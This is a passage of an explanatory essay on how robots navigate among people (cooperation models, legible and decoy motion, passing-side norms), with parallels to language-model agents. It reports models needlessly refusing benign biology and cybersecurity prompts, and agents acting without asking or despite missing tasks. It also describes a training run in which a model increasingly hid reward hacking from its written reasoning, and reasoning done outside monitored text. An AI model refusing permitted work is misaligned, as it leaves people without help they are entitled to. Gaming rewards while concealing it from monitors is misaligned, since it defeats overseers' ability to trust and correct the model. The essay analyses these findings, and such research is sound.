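What looks like cooperation can also be people just moving aside. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017) says that a planner is overcautious if it underestimates cooperation and overaggressive if it overestimates it. An engineer can easily make the second mistake with the joint model, where the width of each party's distribution represents how willing that party is to compromise. If the robot's distribution is narrow and everyone else's is wide, the most probable outcome is that people go round the robot. This forecast may be correct, since most people do get out of a robot's way, but the robot would be relying on people to accommodate it without accommodating them.

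The cafeteria trial can't settle this objection because it measured safety and travel time, not how far diners stepped aside or whether they minded. Mavrogiannis and colleagues add that many planners assume everyone makes decisions the same way, although real pedestrians may be distracted or in a hurry. Someone on crutches may be unable to move 25 centimetres aside at short notice. But a robot that doesn't rely on anyone's cooperation can also cause problems for others, because when it stops it can block a path, as delivery robots have done on pavements. It seems sensible for a robot to expect a little cooperation, check whether it is happening, and give way if it is not.

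A robot can also ask people to let it through. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes earlier work in which a simulated robot asks permission to pass between two people who are talking. Another system used speech, arm movements and touch to clear its way, and its developers found that this solved the freezing problem and improved people's opinion of the robot.

### Language-model agents that refuse or ask

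A language model that refuses a harmless request looks rather like a frozen robot, because both treat a safe course as unsafe. How often this happens depends heavily on the subject. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on harmless prompts that look dangerous. The models refused 0.4 to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older collection, but 15.2 to 45.2% of those in another, FalseReject.

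Biology is one of the worst areas for needless refusals. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of trials with benign research prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%, though these figures are based on only 12 prompts, each tried five times. Mistral Large 3 refused in 0.6% of all trials, but two-thirds of all trials used prompts from outside the benign group, so it may be too permissive. Framing the same prompts differently raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%.

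Developers accept some of these refusals deliberately. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen a wider safety margin for the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5.1, and that they would still block some benign uses. This margin resembles the large circle that a cautious engineer draws around each pedestrian. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity-related coding tasks show the trade-off. The model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but it also refused harmless ones more often. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an outside tester, Vals AI, recorded nearly 100% refusals from Claude Fable 5 on biology and cybersecurity questions. But Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal for the same model on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

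Agents that carry out tasks can stop in a milder way, by asking the user. Measurements of this mostly show too little caution. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred parts of the instructions for 48 computer tasks. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. When the goal was missing, agents asked for information or permission in 31.8% of runs. When the constraints were missing, such as which files were off limits, they asked in only 4.9%. They finished the task in 77.5% of those runs but kept to the intended constraints in only 4.7%. A norm-following agent has to notice unwritten rules, though it is a little harsh to mark one down for breaking a rule that nobody told it.

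The harness had a large effect on how often agents asked questions. On average, they asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs with NullClaw and in 8.5 to 10.7% with the other three harnesses. Models also differed in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), where GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of 100 underspecified sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, when an agent may already have acted on a wrong guess.

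An agent may also detect that something is missing and carry on. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the task description with a row of x's. GPT-5.6 Sol still took an ordinary action in 37 to 95% of responses, depending on the simulated environment, and some models wrote that there was no task but then acted anyway.

Telling agents to ask more questions can also make them ask needless ones. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, agents prompted to ask questions asked many on ambiguous tasks, but also many on tasks that were already fully specified. The needless questions were mostly about style or about information already in the prompt or data. A prompt that discouraged questions removed most of these, but agents then often silently picked an interpretation when the task was ambiguous.

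Needless questions also make the useful ones less effective. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar permission prompts. If an agent asks about every action, its user may therefore start approving all of them, including one that needed a closer look.

The parallel with freezing is closest in scoring. A model that refuses everything gets full marks on a test that counts only harmful actions, just as the cafeteria's safety measure favoured a robot that waited for the crowd to leave. Some newer tests also account for excessive caution. *LHAW* (2026) measures how much an agent's performance improves per question asked, and *DelegationBench* (2026) uses a human reference to assess whether agents ask too much or too little. *DelegationBench* also shows that models ask less often when acting than their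 own judgements about the same scenarios suggest, so asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does.

The parallel does not extend to the remedy. Joint prediction works because the robot and the people move through the same space at the same time, and each can see and adjust to the other within about a second. Nothing comparable happens when a model refuses a biology question. The refusal comes from training or a separate filter, so predicting the user's next move better would not remove it.

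Agents that ask need to predict whether somebody will be free to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents whose questions compete for one person's attention. While a question is pending, an agent can continue with steps that don't depend on the answer, or search existing records and withdraw the question if it finds the answer there, an option few robots in a corridor have. A robot that stops can also get in everyone's way, whereas an agent that stops to ask mainly delays its own user. If the agent doesn't ask, it may inconvenience a bystander, such as a colleague whose meeting it moves.

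## Motion that shows where the robot is going

People can only make room for a robot if they can tell where it is heading. A robot that drives down the middle of a corridor and turns at the last moment may keep a comfortable distance from everyone and still leave them guessing which side to take. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that motion that makes a robot's intentions clear differs from motion that people expect, and that improving one often worsens the other. Roboticists had often assumed that a robot would make its intentions clear by moving as people expected.

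Motion is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer its goal. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Psychologists also distinguish these opposite inferences in human action. Someone who sees a person pouring beans into a grinder infers that the person wants coffee, while someone who already knows this expects the person to pour the beans into the grinder.

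Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together. A direct reach is predictable, but for most of the way it could be aimed at either bottle. If the arm swings out to the right, it shows early on that it is reaching for the right-hand bottle, but someone who knew the goal would not expect the detour. With only one bottle, a direct reach would be both predictable and clear, because it could have only one goal.

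### A model of the observer

To plan legible motion, a robot needs a model of what an observer would infer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that people expect a robot to be efficient, as measured by some cost C such as the length of its path, but allow for some inefficiency. A path's probability falls exponentially with its cost:

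P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−C(path))

The cheapest path is therefore the most predictable one. Bayes' rule turns this expectation into a guess about the goal. An observer who has watched the robot go from its start, S, to a point Q asks how efficient it would be to reach each goal by way of Q. An exact answer would add up every possible way of finishing the journey. Dragan and Srinivasa count only the best one:

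P(goal | path from S to Q) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−C(path from S to Q) − V(Q)) / exp(−V(S))

V(Q) is the lowest cost of any path from Q to that goal, V(S) is the lowest cost from the start, and P(goal) is the probability the observer gave that goal before the robot moved.

A robot starts at (0, 0) and heads for (1, 4), but an observer initially thinks (−1, 4) is an equally likely goal. The observer also assumes that, for a given goal, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(−length). Halfway along the straight path, at (0.5, 2), the robot is 2.06 units from the true goal and 2.50 from the other. The true goal is then exp(2.50 − 2.06) = 1.55 times as likely as the other, a probability of about 61%. If the robot detours through (1.5, 2) instead, the distances at that point are 2.06 and 3.20, and the probability rises to about 76%. The detour makes the path about 11% longer, and an observer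 who already knew the goal would consider it about 0.65 times as probable as the straight path.

Early clues are worth more, because they leave people time to react. The legibility score therefore averages the probability of the true goal over the journey, with a weight f(t) that favours the beginning:

legibility = sum of f(t) × P(true goal | path up to t), divided by the sum of f(t)

A simple choice for the weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the journey. Sampling the example at the start and after each quarter of the way, at constant speed, gives these values:

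| Share of path covered | Weight | Straight path | Bowed path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| One quarter | 0.75 | 54% | 60% |
| One half | 0.50 | 61% | 73% |
| Three quarters | 0.25 | 73% | 80% |
| Weighted average | | 56% | 61% |

(The bowed path reaches (1.5, 2) slightly after its halfway point, so the table has 73% there and not 76%.)

The planner starts from the most predictable path and changes it in small steps that raise the score. The exaggerated sideways swing comes from this optimisation, not from a programmed rule. The swing is larger when the goals are closer together. The path to a goal in the middle of a row has no swing, because any swing would point to one of its neighbours. In a scene with an obstacle, the planner moved the path much closer to the obstacle than people would expect, because this better distinguished the two goals. If the obstacle were a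 person, an engineer would have to decide how to weigh legibility against personal space.

The percentages also depend on the scale of the cost. If every distance in the example doubled, the straight path would give 71% at its halfway point. The scale represents how strictly an observer expects efficiency, which researchers can learn only by asking people or watching how they react.

### What observers made of it

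In the first of two experiments, Dragan and Srinivasa had 432 online participants watch slowed-down videos of a character reaching for one of two nearby objects. The character was a simulated point robot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human whose head was cropped out so that the eyes would not reveal the goal. Each character had a direct path and an exaggerated one.

To measure predictability, the team told some participants the goal, had them draw the path they expected, and then asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Other participants were not told the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they could identify it. A wrong guess scored 0, and a correct guess scored higher the earlier it came. Guesses averaged 6.75 for the exaggerated paths and 5.73 for the direct ones, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The direct paths matched expectations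 better, by 0.8 of a point on average. Exaggerating the path therefore made the goal easier to identify but the motion less predictable, though both effects were small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation in the answers.

The model did worst on HERB. People expected the direct path more than the exaggerated one for the point robot and, according to the team, for the human (the paper gives a p-value of 0.28 there, probably a misprint for 0.028), but not for HERB. The team then asked five other people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and each imagined a different path. One thought HERB's big hand would knock over the other object if it went straight. Another expected the robot to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. An engineer who assumes that everyone expects the shortest path will therefore misjudge what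 many people find predictable, especially when the robot has an unfamiliar body.

In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that aims to replace the assumed cost with data about what people expect. They suggest collecting examples of how people would want the robot to move in a given task, fitting a probability distribution to them, and then lowering the probability of movements that people interrupt. The data would still come from particular people in particular settings, and the team says that researchers should check the estimates against surprise, anticipation and other measures in new conditions.

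### Too much exaggeration

In the observer model, a wider swing is always better. If the robot in the example went through (3, 2), the model would assign the true goal a probability of 84% at that point, although the path would be 56% longer than the straight one. The cost of the path so far is the same whichever goal the robot has, so it cancels out when the model compares goals. However strange the path becomes, the model doesn't include the possibility that the robot is broken or going somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that with a cost based on squared speed, the optimisation can make a path arbitrarily unpredictable.

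Their solution, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, had already presented, is a trust region. The planner may only consider paths whose cost stays below a limit, β (beta):

C(path) ≤ β

With β at 5, the robot in the example could go through (1.5, 2), where the total is 4.56, but not through (3, 2), where the total of 6.43 exceeds the limit. The limit keeps the robot's motion close enough to what people expect for the observer model to be believable.

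The second experiment tested seven limits with the point robot, from one that allowed only the straight path to a β of 320. These values are in units of squared speed and are unrelated to the 5 in the example. The team recruited 320 people and kept 297 of their answers. Each person watched one 28-second video and stopped it when they recognised the robot's goal. The effect was much larger than in the first experiment, with the limit accounting for about a fifth of the variation in scores. Legibility peaked at a β of 40.

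The team had expected legibility to fall at the highest limits, but it did not fall significantly. However, the individual scores showed that people who saw the most exaggerated path either answered almost at once or waited until near the end, so the middle of the path might have been confusing. The team then showed 90 more people only the first half of a path and asked them what the goal was and how confident they were. People guessed more accurately and were more confident with a β of 40 than with the straight path or a β of 320. With 320, they also believed more strongly that the robot was heading for neither object.

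The evidence that too much exaggeration confuses people comes mainly from the follow-up, in which they watched a dot on a screen. The claim is still plausible, since anyone would wonder about a robot that set off sideways. The value of 40 depends on the scene and the cost function, so engineers can't reuse it, but they could repeat the procedure by widening the limit until observers stop getting better at guessing the goal.

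Motion can also be unpredictable without being exaggerated. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot can make its goal clear and still surprise people by jittering or abruptly changing its route. They recommend that robots fall back on simple, recognisable behaviour when uncertain, and use lights or speech to supplement clear motion rather than replace it.

### Legible motion on wheels

A waiter robot in a restaurant has a version of the two-bottle problem, with customers in place of bottles. Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024), in *Legibot*, built a planner for this setting. It works out the path it would normally take to each person who might be its target, then adds two terms to the usual cost function:

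total cost = task cost + λ₁ × similarity cost + λ₂ × visibility cost

The similarity cost rises when the robot moves in the direction it would take towards the wrong customer, and falls when it moves as expected towards the right one. The visibility cost keeps the robot where the customer can see it. The planner assumes that people see 120 degrees in front of them and ignores the parts of a path outside that view, because people can't infer where the robot is going from movement they can't see.

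The team showed 132 people videos of a simulated Pepper robot from a customer's point of view. The videos covered the first three-quarters of the route in three segments. After each segment, participants said whether the robot was coming to them or to the other person, or that they were not sure. The team combined the shares of correct answers into a score that gave the most weight to the first segment. The score's 95% range, or something close to it, was 0.75 to 0.85 for the legible planner and 0.5 to 0.6 for the ordinary one. People did better with the legible planner in the first two segments, but about equally well with either planner by the third.

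This result is encouraging because the gain came early, when it is most useful, and because the planner recalculates as people move. But the participants watched a screen with nothing else to do and had been asked to guess the target. The team also ran the planner on a real Pepper in a laboratory. This showed that it works on a robot, but the team did not measure whether people understood the robot better. They warn that the similarity cost can make the robot zigzag, and leave the choice of weights open. A trust region might reduce the zigzagging, since *Legibot* has no hard limit on how strange a path may become.

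In a corridor, people often need to know which side the robot will take more than where it will end up. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that treats "pass on the left" and "pass on the right" as the possible goals, and that emphasises legibility more when the situation is ambiguous.

One experiment found that supervisors benefited little from knowing a robot's goal earlier, although this should help them catch its mistakes. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people watched a robot arm place coloured shapes into matching holes. They could take hold of the arm and redirect it whenever they thought it was about to go wrong. Each person supervised 64 attempts by an arm that moved legibly, predictably or misleadingly, and that would have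 succeeded on its own in either 25% or 75% of attempts.

Legible motion did not significantly improve people's judgement of whether the robot needed correcting, and the study found no evidence that it led them to step in earlier. The robot's record mattered more. People failed to correct 11% of the weak robot's mistakes and 3% of the competent robot's. They also needlessly interrupted 10% of the competent robot's attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2% of the weak one's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt.

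People who pushed harder on the arm generally placed the shape more precisely, but with the weak robot this link was looser when its motion was legible than when it was predictable. A robot that learns from corrections should therefore be careful about treating a forceful push as a precise one. With only ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of legibility. It does suggest that people can read a robot's goal and still decide whether to intervene based on the robot's reputation.

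### Observers with conflicting interests

Some observers should not learn where a robot is going. A hospital robot carrying controlled drugs might need to be clear to nurses and unclear to a thief. Yammanuru and colleagues give each observer a field of view and a motive, from +1 for a fully trusted observer to −1 for a fully hostile one. Their planner looks for the path that maximises

sum over trusted observers of motive × legibility + sum over hostile observers of |motive| × (1 − legibility)

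and it calculates each observer's legibility only from the part of the path that this observer can see. The planner can deal with a hostile observer by staying out of view or by heading for a decoy goal and turning away late.

In one simulated scene, a trusted and a hostile observer had partly overlapping views. The straight path had a legibility of 0.44 for both. A decoy path raised this to 0.54 for the trusted observer and lowered it to 0.29 for the hostile one. A path outside the hostile observer's view was just as legible to the trusted observer and gave the hostile one no evidence of where the robot was going. In another scene, a strongly hostile observer's view lay entirely inside that of a weakly trusted one, and the team showed only the decoy strategy. Misleading the hostile observer there reduced legibility for the trusted one from 0.44 to 0.37.

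These observers are mathematical models that are stationary and do not learn. A person who had seen the decoy trick a few times might start to expect it, as the team acknowledges. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) present a planner that can be adjusted to produce deliberately ambiguous, predictable or highly legible motion, with gradations in between, but they too have tested it only in simulation, without human participants.

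The decoy strategy uses the legibility formula almost unchanged. The planner replaces the true goal with the decoy, producing a path that leads an observer to infer the wrong goal quickly and confidently. The formula therefore works equally well for honest and misleading motion, and the designer's choice of goal determines which it produces.

### Plans and written reasoning

A language-model agent that works in software takes a series of steps that somebody may be watching, as they might watch a robot cross a room. By analogy, the agent is predictable if it does what a user who knows the task would expect, and legible if the user can tell early on what it is about to do. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a team meeting, and it begins by reading five calendars. That step would fit many plans. If the agent first says that it will move a colleague's appointment to free up Thursday morning,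 the user can object before it does.

Besides stated plans, another signal of intent is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this text as a boon for safety researchers, who can read how a model reached its answer. As the title indicates, however, the text may leave out things that influenced the answer.

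Misleading people about a plan takes less effort with words than with motion. A robot that pretends to head for the left-hand table has to travel towards it, which takes time, and it must eventually turn where people can see. An agent can simply write that it will leave a file alone and then delete it. The observer model works for robots because the movement that people interpret is also the movement that gets the robot to its goal. With a written plan, the link between what an agent writes and what it does depends on how developers trained the model.

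Training can weaken that link by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

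Someone who read only the reasoning from this run would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the signs in the solutions are a fair count of the hacks, those that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start. Mentions of hacking stayed about constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was not exposed to the penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The penalised run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google gives the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

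This could have happened without the model intending to deceive anyone. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and training rewarded both. Not mentioning them is often the easier change, and it lets the model keep the good grades the shortcuts earn. A developer who rewards reasoning for looking honest, or plans for reassuring the user, could run into the same problem, because the reward depends on what a reader would believe rather than on what the model does.

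Some models may also be able to keep things out of their reasoning when they have a motive to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning, though this doesn't show that it uses the ability to hide anything. Models may also do some reasoning without writing it down. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models. A monitor that reads only the text could miss this work.

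Written reasoning is still worth reading. Even at the end of Google's accidental experiment, the model's reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, which a monitor could have caught. A mention of a shortcut is a strong reason to investigate, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model took no shortcut, especially after training that penalised such mentions.

The robot experiments suggest a way to test the signals of software agents. Researchers could show people an agent's plan and the first half of its reasoning, ask what the agent will do next and how sure they are, and compare their answers with the log of its actions. If people were confident but wrong, the signal would be readable but false. This check was easy in the robot videos because the arm ended up at one of two objects. An agent's log can contain hundreds of actions, and researchers would need to look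 for side effects that weren't in the plan, such as a deleted file or a colleague's cancelled appointment.

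## Passing on the right as a rule built into training

Two people who meet head-on in a corridor hardly need to read each other's intentions if both keep to the same side, whichever side that is. Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, had 40 people walk along a corridor in Bordeaux. Walkers slightly preferred to pass a standing person on the right, and the preference was stronger when both people were moving, so mutual adjustment strengthened a weak individual habit. In the circle experiments that Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2019) report in *Go left or right?*, around 70% of participants chose the right. Handedness made no significant difference, which suggests that the preference is more a custom than a bodily habit.

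An engineer can program a custom such as passing on the right directly. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) describes early hallway robots that moved to the culturally appropriate side well before meeting anyone. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) built the custom into training instead. They argued that it is hard to specify exactly how people step aside, but easy to specify what breaks the rule.

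### Why agents settle on a side

The team built on an earlier system called CADRL (collision avoidance with deep reinforcement learning), which trained simulated agents to reach their goals quickly without colliding. The reward didn't depend on which side the agents passed each other on, and they could neither communicate nor see each other's goals. Yet two identical agents that had to swap places passed each other on the right.

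This was possible because both agents ran the same policy. When two identical agents approach head-on, each has the same view from its own position, so the policy gives both the same move. They pass each other if each steps to its own right, or if each steps to its own left.

Training can turn a slight preference for one side into a fixed habit. Suppose a clean pass gets a reward of 1, a collision gets 0, and the partner goes right with probability p. The average reward is then p for going right and 1 − p for going left. If p starts at 0.55, going right has the higher average reward, so training makes it more common. The partner runs the same policy, so p rises too, which further increases the advantage of going right. If p starts at 0.45, the same process leads to passing on the left.

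In CADRL, the side on which agents learned to pass depended largely on the network's initial values and the random encounters used in training. The resulting habit was also less general than a human rule. Agents that started slightly offset from each other still passed on the right, but with a larger offset they took the shorter way round. A pair with different sizes and speeds passed on the left.

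### How a small penalty selects the custom

The 2017 system, SA-CADRL (the added letters stand for "socially aware"), adds a second term to the reward:

total reward = R_col + R_norm

R_norm = q if the nearest agent is in a penalty zone, and 0 otherwise

R_col rewards reaching the goal and penalises collisions and gaps under 0.2 metres. A discount makes the goal worth less the later an agent reaches it, which encourages speed. The number q is a fixed penalty. For right-hand traffic, the zones cover these situations:

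- **Passing:** an oncoming agent is 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to the right, so the two are about to pass on the left.
- **Overtaking:** a slower agent is up to 3 metres ahead and up to 1 metre to the left, so the faster one is about to overtake on the right.
- **Crossing:** an agent within 2 metres is crossing from the left, and the two are moving around each other in the wrong direction.

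The passing and crossing penalties apply only when an agent is more than 3 metres from its goal. Mirroring the zones gives left-hand rules.

The penalty can be small because both customs are otherwise equally good. In the points example, taking 0.2 off every step to the left moves the tipping point for p from 0.5 to 0.4. A policy that starts at 0.45 now ends on the right, but one that starts at 0.3 still ends on the left because its partner steps left too often. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem because random exploration rarely led agents to try the other side for a whole encounter, so they mirrored some of the simulated paths during training. Without mirroring, policies could still pass on the wrong side after 2,000 training episodes.

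The size of the zones could be approximate. Training converged within 700 episodes with the original zones and after 1,250 with zones 30% smaller, and the resulting behaviour was much the same. Larger zones could make training unstable.

The team trained the agents on random encounters among two to four agents with typical pedestrian sizes and speeds. A neural network estimated how good each situation was for an agent, and the agent chose the velocity with the best expected result. More than 90% of the encounters were easy, so the team kept a separate store of those that ended in collisions and trained the network on them too. Training the four-agent network for 3,000 episodes took about nine hours.

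### Simulation results and a trial on campus

The team compared three copies of the new policy with CADRL and with ORCA, the method in which each agent does half the work of avoiding a collision, on 200 random test cases balanced between left and right. The table gives the results for two agents. Extra time is the average delay compared with going straight to the goal, and the other columns show how often each method followed the right-hand rule.

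| Method | Extra time | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 0.46 s | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| CADRL | 0.25 s | 63% | 62% | 57% |
| New policy, no norm term | 0.27 s | 90% | 68% | 37% |
| New policy, left-hand term | 0.30 s | 2% | 15% | 14% |
| New policy, right-hand term | 0.31 s | 98% | 85% | 83% |

Without the norm term, the new policy developed a strong preference for both passing and overtaking on the right, a combination that no country uses as a rule of the road. With the norm term, it learned a consistent set of rules, either right-handed or left-handed. The paper reports that the norm term increases extra time by about 20%, which fits a comparison with CADRL. Compared with the same policy without the norm term, the increase is 11 to 15%, or a few hundredths of a second per trip. With four agents, the right-hand policy followed the rule less often: in 88% of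 cases when passing, 71% when crossing and 70% when overtaking.

These percentages show that the policy learned to avoid the penalty zones, but not that people would find its behavior polite. The team counted a violation when an agent spent more than half a second in one of those zones, so the test used the same definition as the training. *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) later turned side preference into a general measure for comparing planners. That measure records which side a robot takes but not whether the side suited the person it met.

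The team then put the right-hand policy on a wheeled vehicle with a laser scanner, depth cameras and webcams, and sent it to ten random destinations in a busy university building. Successive destinations were more than 50 metres apart on average. The vehicle drove at 1.2 metres per second, about walking pace, and an average of 10.2 people a minute came within 2 metres of it. They were ordinary students and tourists. A safety driver walked about five metres behind and never had to intervene.

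This is good evidence that the policy could cope with real pedestrians, who had not trained with it, but weaker evidence about the norm. The team reports that the vehicle generally passed on the right, but gives no count. They also did not run the vehicle without the norm term for comparison or ask the pedestrians what they thought.

In this system, engineers chose the custom, drew the zones and set the size of the penalty. Through training, the system learned when to start turning, how far to turn and when following the rule would take too much time. Nothing in the training could show whether the engineers had chosen the correct custom.

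### When keeping right is wrong

The simulated agents all learned alongside partners with the same policy, which makes agreement easy. Partners trained elsewhere can have a different convention. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained groups of ten agents to drive around a small grid. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent did well in its own group but received much less reward among agents with the opposite convention.

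They fixed this by adding a training reward for matching recorded actions from the group the agent will join. Twenty recorded actions, two for each driver, were enough for agents to learn to drive on the group's side of the road, although an agent that only imitated those 20 actions drove badly. A robot could therefore learn a local custom from a few observations, without an engineer choosing it. But the groups in this experiment had settled on one stable custom. If three in ten people go left, as in the circle experiments, a robot also needs practice with partners who break the rule.

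The preferred side also differs between countries. Moussaïd and colleagues note that pedestrians in Japan prefer the left. In *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019), between 17 and 20 of every 32 walkers in Japan turned left to get around a box in a corridor. Engineers could install the left-hand policy there, but a policy that keeps left in 98% of encounters would go left much more consistently than those walkers did.

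Even in one building, the best side depends on the situation. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) reports an online survey about slow self-driving carts, in which people answering as pedestrians preferred the cart on the left of a corridor when everyone was walking the same way. Francis and colleagues list test scenarios that include a narrow doorway, where the question is who goes first, and a blind corner. If the corridor bends right at the corner, a robot that keeps right stays close to the inside wall, where people coming the other way see it late.

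The 2017 policy can break its rule, but only to save time or avoid a collision, because its reward includes no other reason to. It might cross to the left to save half a second, but nothing in its reward would make it cross for someone feeling their way along the right-hand wall. The reward also has no term for groups, which the team left to future work.

### Conventions among language models

Language models can also settle on an arbitrary convention. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds, but the prompt didn't mention a larger group.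 The models' weights never changed, so the agents adapted only through this short memory.

All four models (three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) reached a convention shared by the whole group, and all but Llama 2 did so within about 15 population rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that chose from 26 letters.

When the team offered only Q and M, agents with empty memories chose each about equally often, but groups settled on one of the two letters more often than chance would explain. The record for Llama 3.1 shows how this happened. Agents almost always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. By the third round, however, they treated the letters differently. An agent that had failed with M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Repeated meetings then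 amplified the difference. A developer who tested single agents at the start of the game would have found no bias.

The team also tested how large a minority had to be to overturn an established convention, by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. Experiments with people had put the threshold at about 25%. The 2% figure came from Llama 3 in groups of 48, where one such agent was enough. Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any minority.

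Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that models may already know the game from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice was best. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models they questioned believed they had only one opponent. If every pair had kept repeating its first successful choice, the group would have stayed divided. The reply is fairly convincing. Knowing the game may explain why agents try to match, but not which letter the group settles on or why a minority can overturn that choice.

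*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) accepts that the winning letter counts as a norm, but notes that the experimenters gave the agents their reason to agree by awarding points. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), 24 GPT-4o agents settled on a shared name without explicit rewards, so agents may not need points to agree.

Group size also affects which convention wins. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that larger groups became more predictable, until every group that reached agreement chose the same word. This took from two to about ten thousand agents, depending on the model and the words. The team simulated the large groups using each model's word probabilities, because running thousands of models would have cost too much. A trial with a few dozen agents could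 therefore suggest that either convention might win, even if a large deployment would always produce the same one.

### When machine conventions meet people

None of these naming games included people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) paired people with GPT-5 in a game where one partner describes an abstract figure and the other picks it out of ten. Pairs of people improved from 81% to 93% correct over five blocks of rounds, and pairs of GPT-5 agents from 56% to 99%. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%. People shortened their descriptions to a few words, such as "ice skater", while GPT-5 kept listing shapes at length. A prompt that made GPT-5 give shorter descriptions with more analogies helped a little, but mixed pairs still did worse than pairs of people. Near-perfect agreement among copies of a model was a poor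 guide to how well it coordinated with people, as it was for the drivers on the grid.

In larger groups, the outcome may depend on who is in the majority. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and agents running a Qwen model together in groups of 24 and had them describe one figure over 40 rounds with changing partners. Descriptions ended up 8% more alike than in an all-human group when three members were agents, and 23% less alike when eight were. With 18 agents and six people, the group again agreed strongly, but on the agents' geometric style of description. The people in that group were less happy with the result than those in the group with three agents. The team ran only one group for each mix, so some of this pattern could be due to chance.

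Robots could put people in a similar position. If most of the traffic in a warehouse corridor is robots that keep left, the few people there will probably keep left too. The count of smooth passes would then be high whether or not those people minded keeping left.

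## Learning manners from human demonstrations

An engineer can turn "keep right" into a few penalty zones because the rule is short, but passing through a line of people is harder to put into rules. A polite person slows down, waits for somebody to notice, and goes through the gap that opens. Roboticists therefore often train a policy to learn such manners from human demonstrations.

### Copying actions or inferring costs

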